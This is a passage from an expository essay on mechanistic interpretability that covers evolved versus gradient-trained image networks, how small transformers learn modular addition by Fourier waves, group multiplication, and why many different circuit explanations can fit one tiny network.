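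Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits information about one concept into disconnected pieces, as when it draws the two sides of a skull separately. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and independent concepts don't affect one another.

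Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make the skull wink or move the apple's stem to a different angle. In the trained networks, it usually distorted the image and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple network, the same weights often affected the fruit, its stem and its colour together. The researchers selected the examples they printed, but they say these are broadly representative and published the complete set.

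The trained networks might contain orderly features that don't line up with single neurons. To check, Kumar and colleagues plotted each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, but the trained skull network looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, and the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways while the trained one still became distorted. These results are good evidence that the networks differ, but they don't rule out orderly features that the tests missed. For example, features in superposition overlap, so no rotation of the axes can give each one its own axis.

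The microprocessor is another reason to be careful about the single-weight test. More than four in ten of its transistors stop every game when disabled, even though the chip has a clear modular design. Disabling a transistor is admittedly a harsher change than adjusting a weight. Still, the test shows that the trained networks are easy to disrupt, and they could be so and still have separate parts.

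### How the route affected the result

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which each search found the image's features. Among the skull's ancestors on Picbreeder, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, a face-like image came later, and the skull came last, building on both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image, without first learning a general rule that the two sides should match.

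An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that a fixed target matters more than whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent. They ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with finished Picbreeder images as targets, instead of having people choose between candidates. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original networks.

The way a network is found therefore affects how easy it is to interpret. No physical constraint shaped the computation in either kind of network, and the two skull networks had the same layers and almost the same output, yet one was much easier to interpret. However, the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because the Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, and people chose the images. Kumar and colleagues point out that people tend to like symmetry. The evolved networks may be easy for people to understand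 partly because people selected their ancestors, even though the users chose between pictures and not between internal structures.

Drawing a single image is also an unusual task. A network that has to draw only one skull can treat the two sides separately without error. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric.

They suspect that large language models have fractured representations too. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. We cannot tell from its correct answers whether it had learned one general method of adding or just more separate ones, because a network can perform well with either kind of organisation, as the skull networks did.

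### Later tests of the hypothesis

Responses in 2025 and 2026 examined the theory and the causes of the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the general hypothesis as the claim that two representations can be equivalent under observation but imply different outcomes under an intervention.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder that tested whether people were essential by having AI models that can interpret images choose the parents. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which draws a skull, altered the image fairly smoothly and usually left it looking like a skull. The network was much less fractured than the gradient-trained ones, but its weights did not separately control features such as the eyes and mouth. This suggests that a search without a fixed target can produce some order without human users,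 although the AI models had learned from material that people made and may share some of their preferences.

To test the role of wiring, Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse connections of an evolved network, randomized its other weights and trained it by gradient descent (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, 2026). With suitable settings, the network developed partly orderly features, many of them symmetric. Gradient descent can therefore do better when it starts from wiring that another search has found.

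Do and colleagues also got more orderly features without evolved wiring. They trained a full network, repeatedly removed neurons whose activation patterns nearly matched that of another neuron in the same layer, and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. Standard methods that removed as many weights did not have this effect, so it mattered which connections remained. The number of layers also had to suit the image, and the method failed when one network had to draw three different images.

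The researchers compared networks by measuring the share of weights that could change without making the object unrecognisable to an AI model. Three standard pruning methods scored zero for the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while the researchers' own method scored above zero for all three. But a weight that barely affects the image also passes this test, so a high score shows that a network is robust, not necessarily that its parts have separate roles.

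The evolved networks may also be better at learning new things. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the Picbreeder networks are less prone than gradient-trained ones to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned when it trains on something else.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce similar order by gradient descent alone. In one version of their method, a second network compresses the activation pattern of each neuron into just two numbers and tries to rebuild the pattern from them. The main network trains to reduce

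total error = drawing error + λ · rebuilding error,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so the main network has a reason to develop them.

In successful runs, the butterfly network's features were more symmetric than those from ordinary training, though it drew the insect's small body slightly less accurately. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who were on the team, had also worked on the 2025 paper, which suggested that good representations might require a search without a fixed target. The new results suggest that a suitable penalty may be enough, although it did not work on every run and the random weights at the start of training could affect how orderly the features became.

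## How small networks learn modular addition

The skull networks each copied a single picture, so a network could do the task perfectly without learning any general rule. Modular addition has an exact rule. It is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network can learn this rule or memorise the answers as a table.

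In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network received two numbers and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right too. The researchers worked out how it did this by studying its weights and activations.

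### Adding by rotation

A transformer first converts each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Attention then combines information from different positions in the input, and a layer of neurons processes the result.

In the trained network, the embedding of a number a consisted mainly of the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k. These two values give the position of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of the way round, so k is called the frequency. The attention and neuron layers then combined the values for the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

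cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights gave each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The candidate 2, at 60 degrees, has the same cosine and sine, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding. The candidates 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, scores −1.

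With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore added waves of five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each wave contributes to the score of an answer that is wrong by a given amount, if the waves are equally strong.

| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
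|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The wave with frequency 14 hardly distinguishes the right answer from one off by 8, but the wave with frequency 35 does. All five waves peak together only at the right answer.

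### Tests of the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. There are 56 possible frequencies for a modulus of 113. Only six were significant in the embedding, and the later layers used five of those. With these five frequencies, the formula above accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

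A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network produces it, so the researchers also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values calculated from formulas. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly raised the loss, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

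Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies. Networks with two layers and networks trained with other moduli also learned it.

This is a decomposition in the sense used for biological mechanisms, because each frequency has a separate role. The neurons that follow one frequency affect the scores almost entirely through that frequency's wave. Simon suggested that a system might look nearly decomposable once we describe it in the right terms, and this network does when we describe it in terms of waves instead of individual weights.

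### From memorised answers to the general rule

By about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorised the training pairs but had not learned the rule, so it still failed on other pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network began forming the rule long before it improved on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, removing them raised the loss by more and more, which means the network was relying less on memory and more on the rule. Its performance on new pairs hardly changed during this time, because the memorised answers still interfered. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank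 sharply, the memorised answers disappeared, and the network began to get new pairs right.

The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Memorising more pairs makes a network more complex, whereas the rule is equally complex however many pairs there are. Once a network can get the training pairs right both by memorising them and by using the rule, the penalty favours the method that needs smaller weights. A network they trained without weight decay memorised the training pairs, never generalised, and showed no sign of forming the rule.

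The training pairs left about 8,900 answers open, which could be filled in 113⁸⁹⁰⁰ ways, so the pairs alone did not determine what the network learned. Weight decay helped select the set of answers that follows the rule, and no physical law was involved. The argument from physical law assumes that networks have nothing that narrows their possibilities the way physical limits do for organisms. This experiment is the main evidence against that assumption.

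Dropout, which turns off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay at some settings, but a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values never led to grokking. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the rule requires the network to spread it out.

Generalisation also depends on the amount of training data. The network generalised immediately when trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, but did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20 per cent or less, even with weight decay.

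Weight decay doesn't create the waves either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network with a single layer of 512 neurons and no attention. Its random starting weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. As training reduces the loss, every frequency in a neuron grows. The one that grows fastest is usually one that starts out strong and well aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. It comes to dominate the neuron, and weight decay then removes what is left of the others.

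*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found traces of the rule even in networks that could not add. It describes taking the positions of the waves from networks that were 0.4 per cent accurate and using them to build idealised networks, which were 95.8 per cent accurate. Weight decay may therefore do more to clean up the rule than to produce it.

Training does not determine the exact frequencies either. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies, and the random starting weights influence which ones a network uses. Similarly, crabs whose stomach circuits have very different settings can share one mechanism.

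### The clock and the pizza

The method Nanda and colleagues described requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it could only add the two embeddings. Both learned to add modulo 59 and arranged the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used the method already described, which they called the clock, and that the other used a new method, which they called the pizza.

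The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies between the centre and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 is on the line through 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to the lines look like slices of a pizza.

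To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Seven o'clock is at 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. One o'clock is at 30 degrees, which also doubles to 60. Neurons can do this approximately without multiplying their inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

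The second factor is the clock's score. The method's weakness is that the first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 9 and 5 the first factor is 0.5, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero.

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. As expected, the network with fixed attention made mistakes on such pairs when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. Accuracy was 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with all six. The ordinary transformer needed only three circles to get everything right. For each of the main circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock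 formula for about 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between these two extremes. As the strength increased, the learned method switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks the switch came at a higher strength, probably because their other layers could do more of the computation. A small change in design can therefore change the method a network learns, even when the task and data stay the same.

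Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the trained one-layer transformers arranged the numbers on circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work.

They had also tried every input to check that the neurons double the angle, but had not explained how the neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) by describing the neuron layer as a form of numerical integration.

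### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us solve a problem with a large modulus by solving several with smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 5 modulo 12, we can use the factors 3 and 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either factor. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, while 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 when divided by 4. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer.

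Lists like these are called cosets. A prime number such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets, but a network can use approximate ones. With frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart get nearly the same value, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. The right answer and the numbers 8 or 16 away from it form an approximate coset. Other frequencies give different approximate cosets, and with a few frequencies, only the right answer is in all of them. Each frequency gives separate information about the answer, as each clicking dial does on Simon's defective safe.

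This also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that with m equally strong waves of random frequencies and a modulus of n, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and 13 for a modulus of a million.

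The researchers tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, across many moduli and training settings. Nearly all first-layer neurons combined one simple wave for each input. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

At this level of description, the clock and the pizza follow the same plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that they are also nearly the same in detail. For each frequency, the inputs to a network's neurons would form a circle if the network multiplied, as the clock requires, and would fill a disc if it averaged. Across hundreds of trained networks, the inputs formed discs with both ordinary and fixed attention, as they did in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock.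 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence that researchers had overstated the difference. It is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that attention in the network trained modulo 113 does multiply waves, although the training conditions also differed. In both accounts, the network turns numbers into waves and finds the answer where the waves line up.

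He and colleagues show how neurons that each give an imperfect answer can get it right together. In an idealised version of their network with a modulus of p, the score of a candidate j for the sum x + y is proportional to

−1 + (p/2) · [j = x + y] + (p/4) · [j = 2x] + (p/4) · [j = 2y],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo p, and 0 otherwise. With p = 23, x = 9 and y = 5, the right answer, 14, gets 10.5. The numbers 18 and 10 get 4.75 each, and all the others get −1. The two false peaks come from the same dependence on the distance between the inputs that weakens the pizza.

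The explanation also accounts for what happens when the function each neuron applies is changed. The neurons replace negative numbers with zero, which is the same as taking ½(x + |x|). Across many neurons the x terms cancel, leaving only the |x| terms. Replacing the original function with |x| or x² after training left the accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas x or x³ reduced it to about 4 per cent.

### Networks that multiply permutations

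Researchers have tried to extend the explanation from clock arithmetic to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. One element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When we combine three elements in a row, we can start with either neighbouring pair and get the same result. The numbers on a clock face form a group under addition. The ways to rearrange n objects, called permutations, also form a group, Sₙ, in which combining two permutations means doing one after the other. S₅ has 120 elements. Unlike in addition, order matters when combining permutations. Swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

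In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an explanation based on representation theory. A representation assigns each element of a group a matrix, or square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. On this account, the network turns a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the product by the matrix of c's inverse and taking the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is largest when c is the correct answer, because c's inverse then undoes the product. On a clock face the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has a trace of 2 cos θ, so this method is the same as the Fourier algorithm.

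One network trained on S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, used a representation whose trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. The right answer leaves all five in place and scores 4, while an answer that is wrong by a single swap leaves three in place and scores 2.

For clock arithmetic, this explanation accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the networks' scores. It accounted for only 59 per cent in the S₅ network, and for 46 to 68 per cent in three networks trained on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon. Yet the weights of all these networks matched the representations closely.

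In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied networks trained on permutations and explained them differently. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, six of the 24 permutations of four objects leave the fourth object in place, and they form a subgroup because combining any two of them also leaves it in place. Combining each of the six with the same permutation gives a coset. This subgroup has four cosets, one for each place where the fourth object can end up. A network that computes which coset the product belongs to for several subgroups can identify the product as the only permutation in all of those cosets.

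The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the weights alone, because the matrices and the cosets both describe where the objects go. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation that connects them. It relies on sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves, so a vector's position identifies a coset. They checked this explanation formally by using it to construct proofs about trained networks.

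McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from only two kinds of group, clock arithmetic and permutations. Groups vary enormously, and *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) notes that one of them, the monster, has about 10⁵³ elements.

### Does this show that networks are explainable?

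The network adds by turning numbers into waves, which no person does. People can still understand this method and use it to predict what happens when they change the network. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, none of the concepts involved is alien. So a network can divide up a task in an unfamiliar way and still be explainable.

However, researchers could recognise sines, cosines and cosets in the weights because mathematicians had studied them long before. Pauling similarly needed to know the dimensions of a protein's parts before he could work out how they fit together. To someone who didn't know Fourier analysis, the weights might have looked like noise, and it is unclear whether anyone would have invented Fourier analysis by studying them.

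Researchers also chose these tasks because they understood them well. A network that has learned to add must in some way reflect the structure of addition, which mathematicians can describe exactly. They have no such description of what makes a sentence persuasive or a picture look like a dog. Even for addition, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training won't necessarily lead a network to use waves just because it can. It criticises an earlier theory of training for assuming that waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries to derive them from the data instead.

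The networks were also tiny, and explaining them took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues thought it unclear whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation people could understand.

Networks with a single layer of neurons and no trainable embedding learn roughly n/2 frequencies when the modulus is n. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

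## How many explanations fit one tiny network

Researchers explained the permutation networks in three different ways, even though they could all read every weight. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) includes this access among six advantages of studying artificial networks instead of brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise. They know every connection and its strength. Many image-recognition networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. The early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can also compute an input that strongly excites a chosen neuron, and they can silence, force or rewrite any neuron. Finally, they can all study the same network, whereas every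 brain is different and eventually dies.

Olah also mentions that, even with access to the network, nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so researchers can't simply narrow the possibilities to a couple of hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them. Pauling could, because his constraints left him with five helices. In an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs. People still have to reverse-engineer such a program, and the microprocessor study showed that this is hard even with complete data.

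Researchers can test whether access makes up for missing constraints by taking a network so small that they can check a huge number of candidate explanations, and counting how many fit both the evidence and the rules of explanation. If only one does, that explanation is identifiable.

### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran this test on networks that had learned simple logic functions. Their main example was exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation had to include the network's algorithm, written as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the location of each gate in the network.

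Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways. The strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where then what" begins with a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself, and then works out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those with an error of zero, where

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree.

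They then looked for a logic gate to match each neuron in the circuit, choosing a cut-off for the neuron and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading of the circuit is valid if running the neurons and then translating the result into zeros and ones gives the same answer as translating first and then applying the gates.

The other strategy, "what then where", begins with an algorithm and searches the network for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, researchers record those neurons' activations on one input, insert them while the network processes another, and check whether the new output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues accepted only matches that scored 100 per cent.

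In the XOR network, 85 different circuits did the task perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms by hand. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

### One circuit with two readings

A second XOR network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. One of its smaller circuits had 24 readings, and two of these differ in how they interpret the same two neurons in the first hidden layer. Both neurons are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The table shows what the neurons mean under each reading, with the first neuron's value listed first.

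| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In Reading 1, the first neuron's cut-off is −0.003 and the second's is 0.693, so the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither". In Reading 2, the cut-offs are 0.321 and 0.230, and the meanings are swapped. In both readings, a neuron in the next layer computes "if not both, then neither", which is false only when exactly one input is 1. The output neuron negates this, which gives XOR.

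The readings are equally simple, but they predict different results from an intervention. Suppose both inputs are 0, and a researcher sets the first neuron to the value it has when one input is 1. On reading 1, the neuron still means 1, so the output should stay at 0. On reading 2, the neuron now means 0 while the second neuron still means 1, so the output should become 1. The experiment would refute at least one reading, but the consistency rule doesn't require this test because it uses only activations that occur when the network runs normally.

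The second strategy, which does use such interventions, left far fewer candidates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched this network, in twelve placements altogether. All four are versions of "at least one input, but not both", and two include a repeated check of the same condition. The explanations therefore differ less in method than the large counts suggest, but they do differ in where the computation happens. In one formula, the step "at least one input is 1" can be placed in either of two neurons.

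### Larger networks and harder training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with different random starting weights. Among networks where the search found any explanations, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one valid circuit reading. The true numbers for the first strategy are higher, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits and assumed that each gate occupies a single neuron.

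Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Adding random noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each remaining circuit had more readings, so the average total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last four layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers, with ten neurons in all, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

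### Matching an algorithm to a network

The interventions in the second strategy come from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability that can guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

An algorithm with one intermediate step computes a value v = f(x) from its input x, then the output y = g(x, v). If we run it on a base input b but replace v with its value for a source input s, the output is g(b, f(s)). If the network implements this algorithm, some part of its activations should hold v. Replacing that part with its value for s should make the network output g(b, f(s)), for every pair of inputs b and s.

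For example, adding 27 and 64 means carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a network uses a separate "carry" step, and we find where it is, we can copy its value from the second sum to the first. The network should then answer 81 instead of 91.

A step of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually convert the activations into new coordinates using a reversible translation, swap some of those coordinates, and translate back. They find the translation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, because they assume that networks represent features as directions, but the theory doesn't require linearity.

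### When almost any algorithm fits almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. If the translation may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
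3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, though in practice language models seem able to produce every output. Roughly, the theorem is true because the activations still contain the whole input. A sufficiently complex translation can therefore compute the algorithm's answer and translate it back into activations that produce that answer, so the explanation attributes to the network a computation that the translation performs.

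The theorem might matter little in practice if nobody could find such translations, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear translation, it perfectly matched models with random weights at every size tested, although these models cannot do the task. The fifth assumption therefore turned out to be unnecessary.

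Linear translations were more discriminating. In a model with 410 million parameters, they matched almost perfectly only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly tracked how well the model did the task. Non-linear translations had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared during fitting, so testing on new cases can expose some false matches. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

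### Linear translations can also mislead

Requiring the translation to be linear does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear translation can still make gender appear to determine whether the next verb is singular or plural.

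Let g be the activation of the unused neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be a direction that controls the verb, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Suppose the translation keeps g but replaces n with n − g. A sentence about a man has g = −1 and n = −1, which becomes (−1, 0). If we swap in the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman, we get (1, 0). Translating back gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model produces a plural verb. The translation has linked g to the verb, although g has no effect on the verb in the model itself.

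Sutter and colleagues found this kind of false feature in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rotation could not locate the "carry" step in two-digit addition, but a slightly more flexible linear translation apparently could. When the researchers removed the two dimensions the translation relied on, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This suggests that the model adds without using those dimensions, but it isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

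The researchers could also see the difference by plotting what happened at each point in the two dimensions. For the false features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. The two directions could line up when the feature was genuine, in this case whether the subject of an ordinary sentence was singular or plural.

### Rules in place of chemistry

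Biologists can use chemistry to rule out many mechanisms, but people who interpret networks have to rule out explanations using rules they choose themselves, such as requiring the translation to be linear, the circuit sparse or the algorithm simple. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that when incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, researchers cannot choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind and have to add assumptions.

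Such rules are harder to check than chemical ones. Pauling's team could test theirs on small crystals, without assuming anything about the helix. Sutter and colleagues ask how anyone can learn whether networks represent information linearly if the methods for finding that information already assume they do. There is evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly. If they do, requiring linearity may sometimes rule out the right explanation, as the whole-number rule did for the Cambridge team.

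Researchers interpreting a network also have to choose which units to treat as its parts. According to *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), choosing neurons, larger components or learned features is a hypothesis, because a mechanism that looks compact in one set of units can look spread out in another. In Simon's example, by contrast, a chemist can identify molecules by the strengths of the bonds.

However, the missing physics is only part of the reason for the ambiguity. The XOR neurons have two readings because people describe three levels of activity with statements that are either true or false. A living neuron with three firing rates would be just as ambiguous, and the counts from Méloux and colleagues don't show that biologists would do better. Here many explanations fit a single network, which is different from the variety among crabs, where each animal has its own settings.

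*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem, with different remedies. Researchers who only observe a network can often fit several models to the same data, and they can reduce the number by restricting which explanations they allow. But a network may also contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. In that case the paper recommends richer and better-targeted interventions, which complete access to the network makes possible.

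### Whether one explanation is necessary

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this view and note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. *Causality is Key* connects the view to constructive empiricism, the position that a scientific theory should predict what we can observe and need not describe hidden reality. On this view, researchers can use a set of features to predict and control a model without claiming that the model really has the corresponding concepts.

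This is reasonable if the explanations give the same predictions for everything the researcher will use them for. The two versions of mechanics do, but the two readings of the XOR neurons give different predictions for a simple intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on new data. Successfully controlling a model isn't enough to show that an explanation is right either. *Mechanistic Tomography* points out that a direction may change a model's behaviour without representing the concept researchers associate with it.

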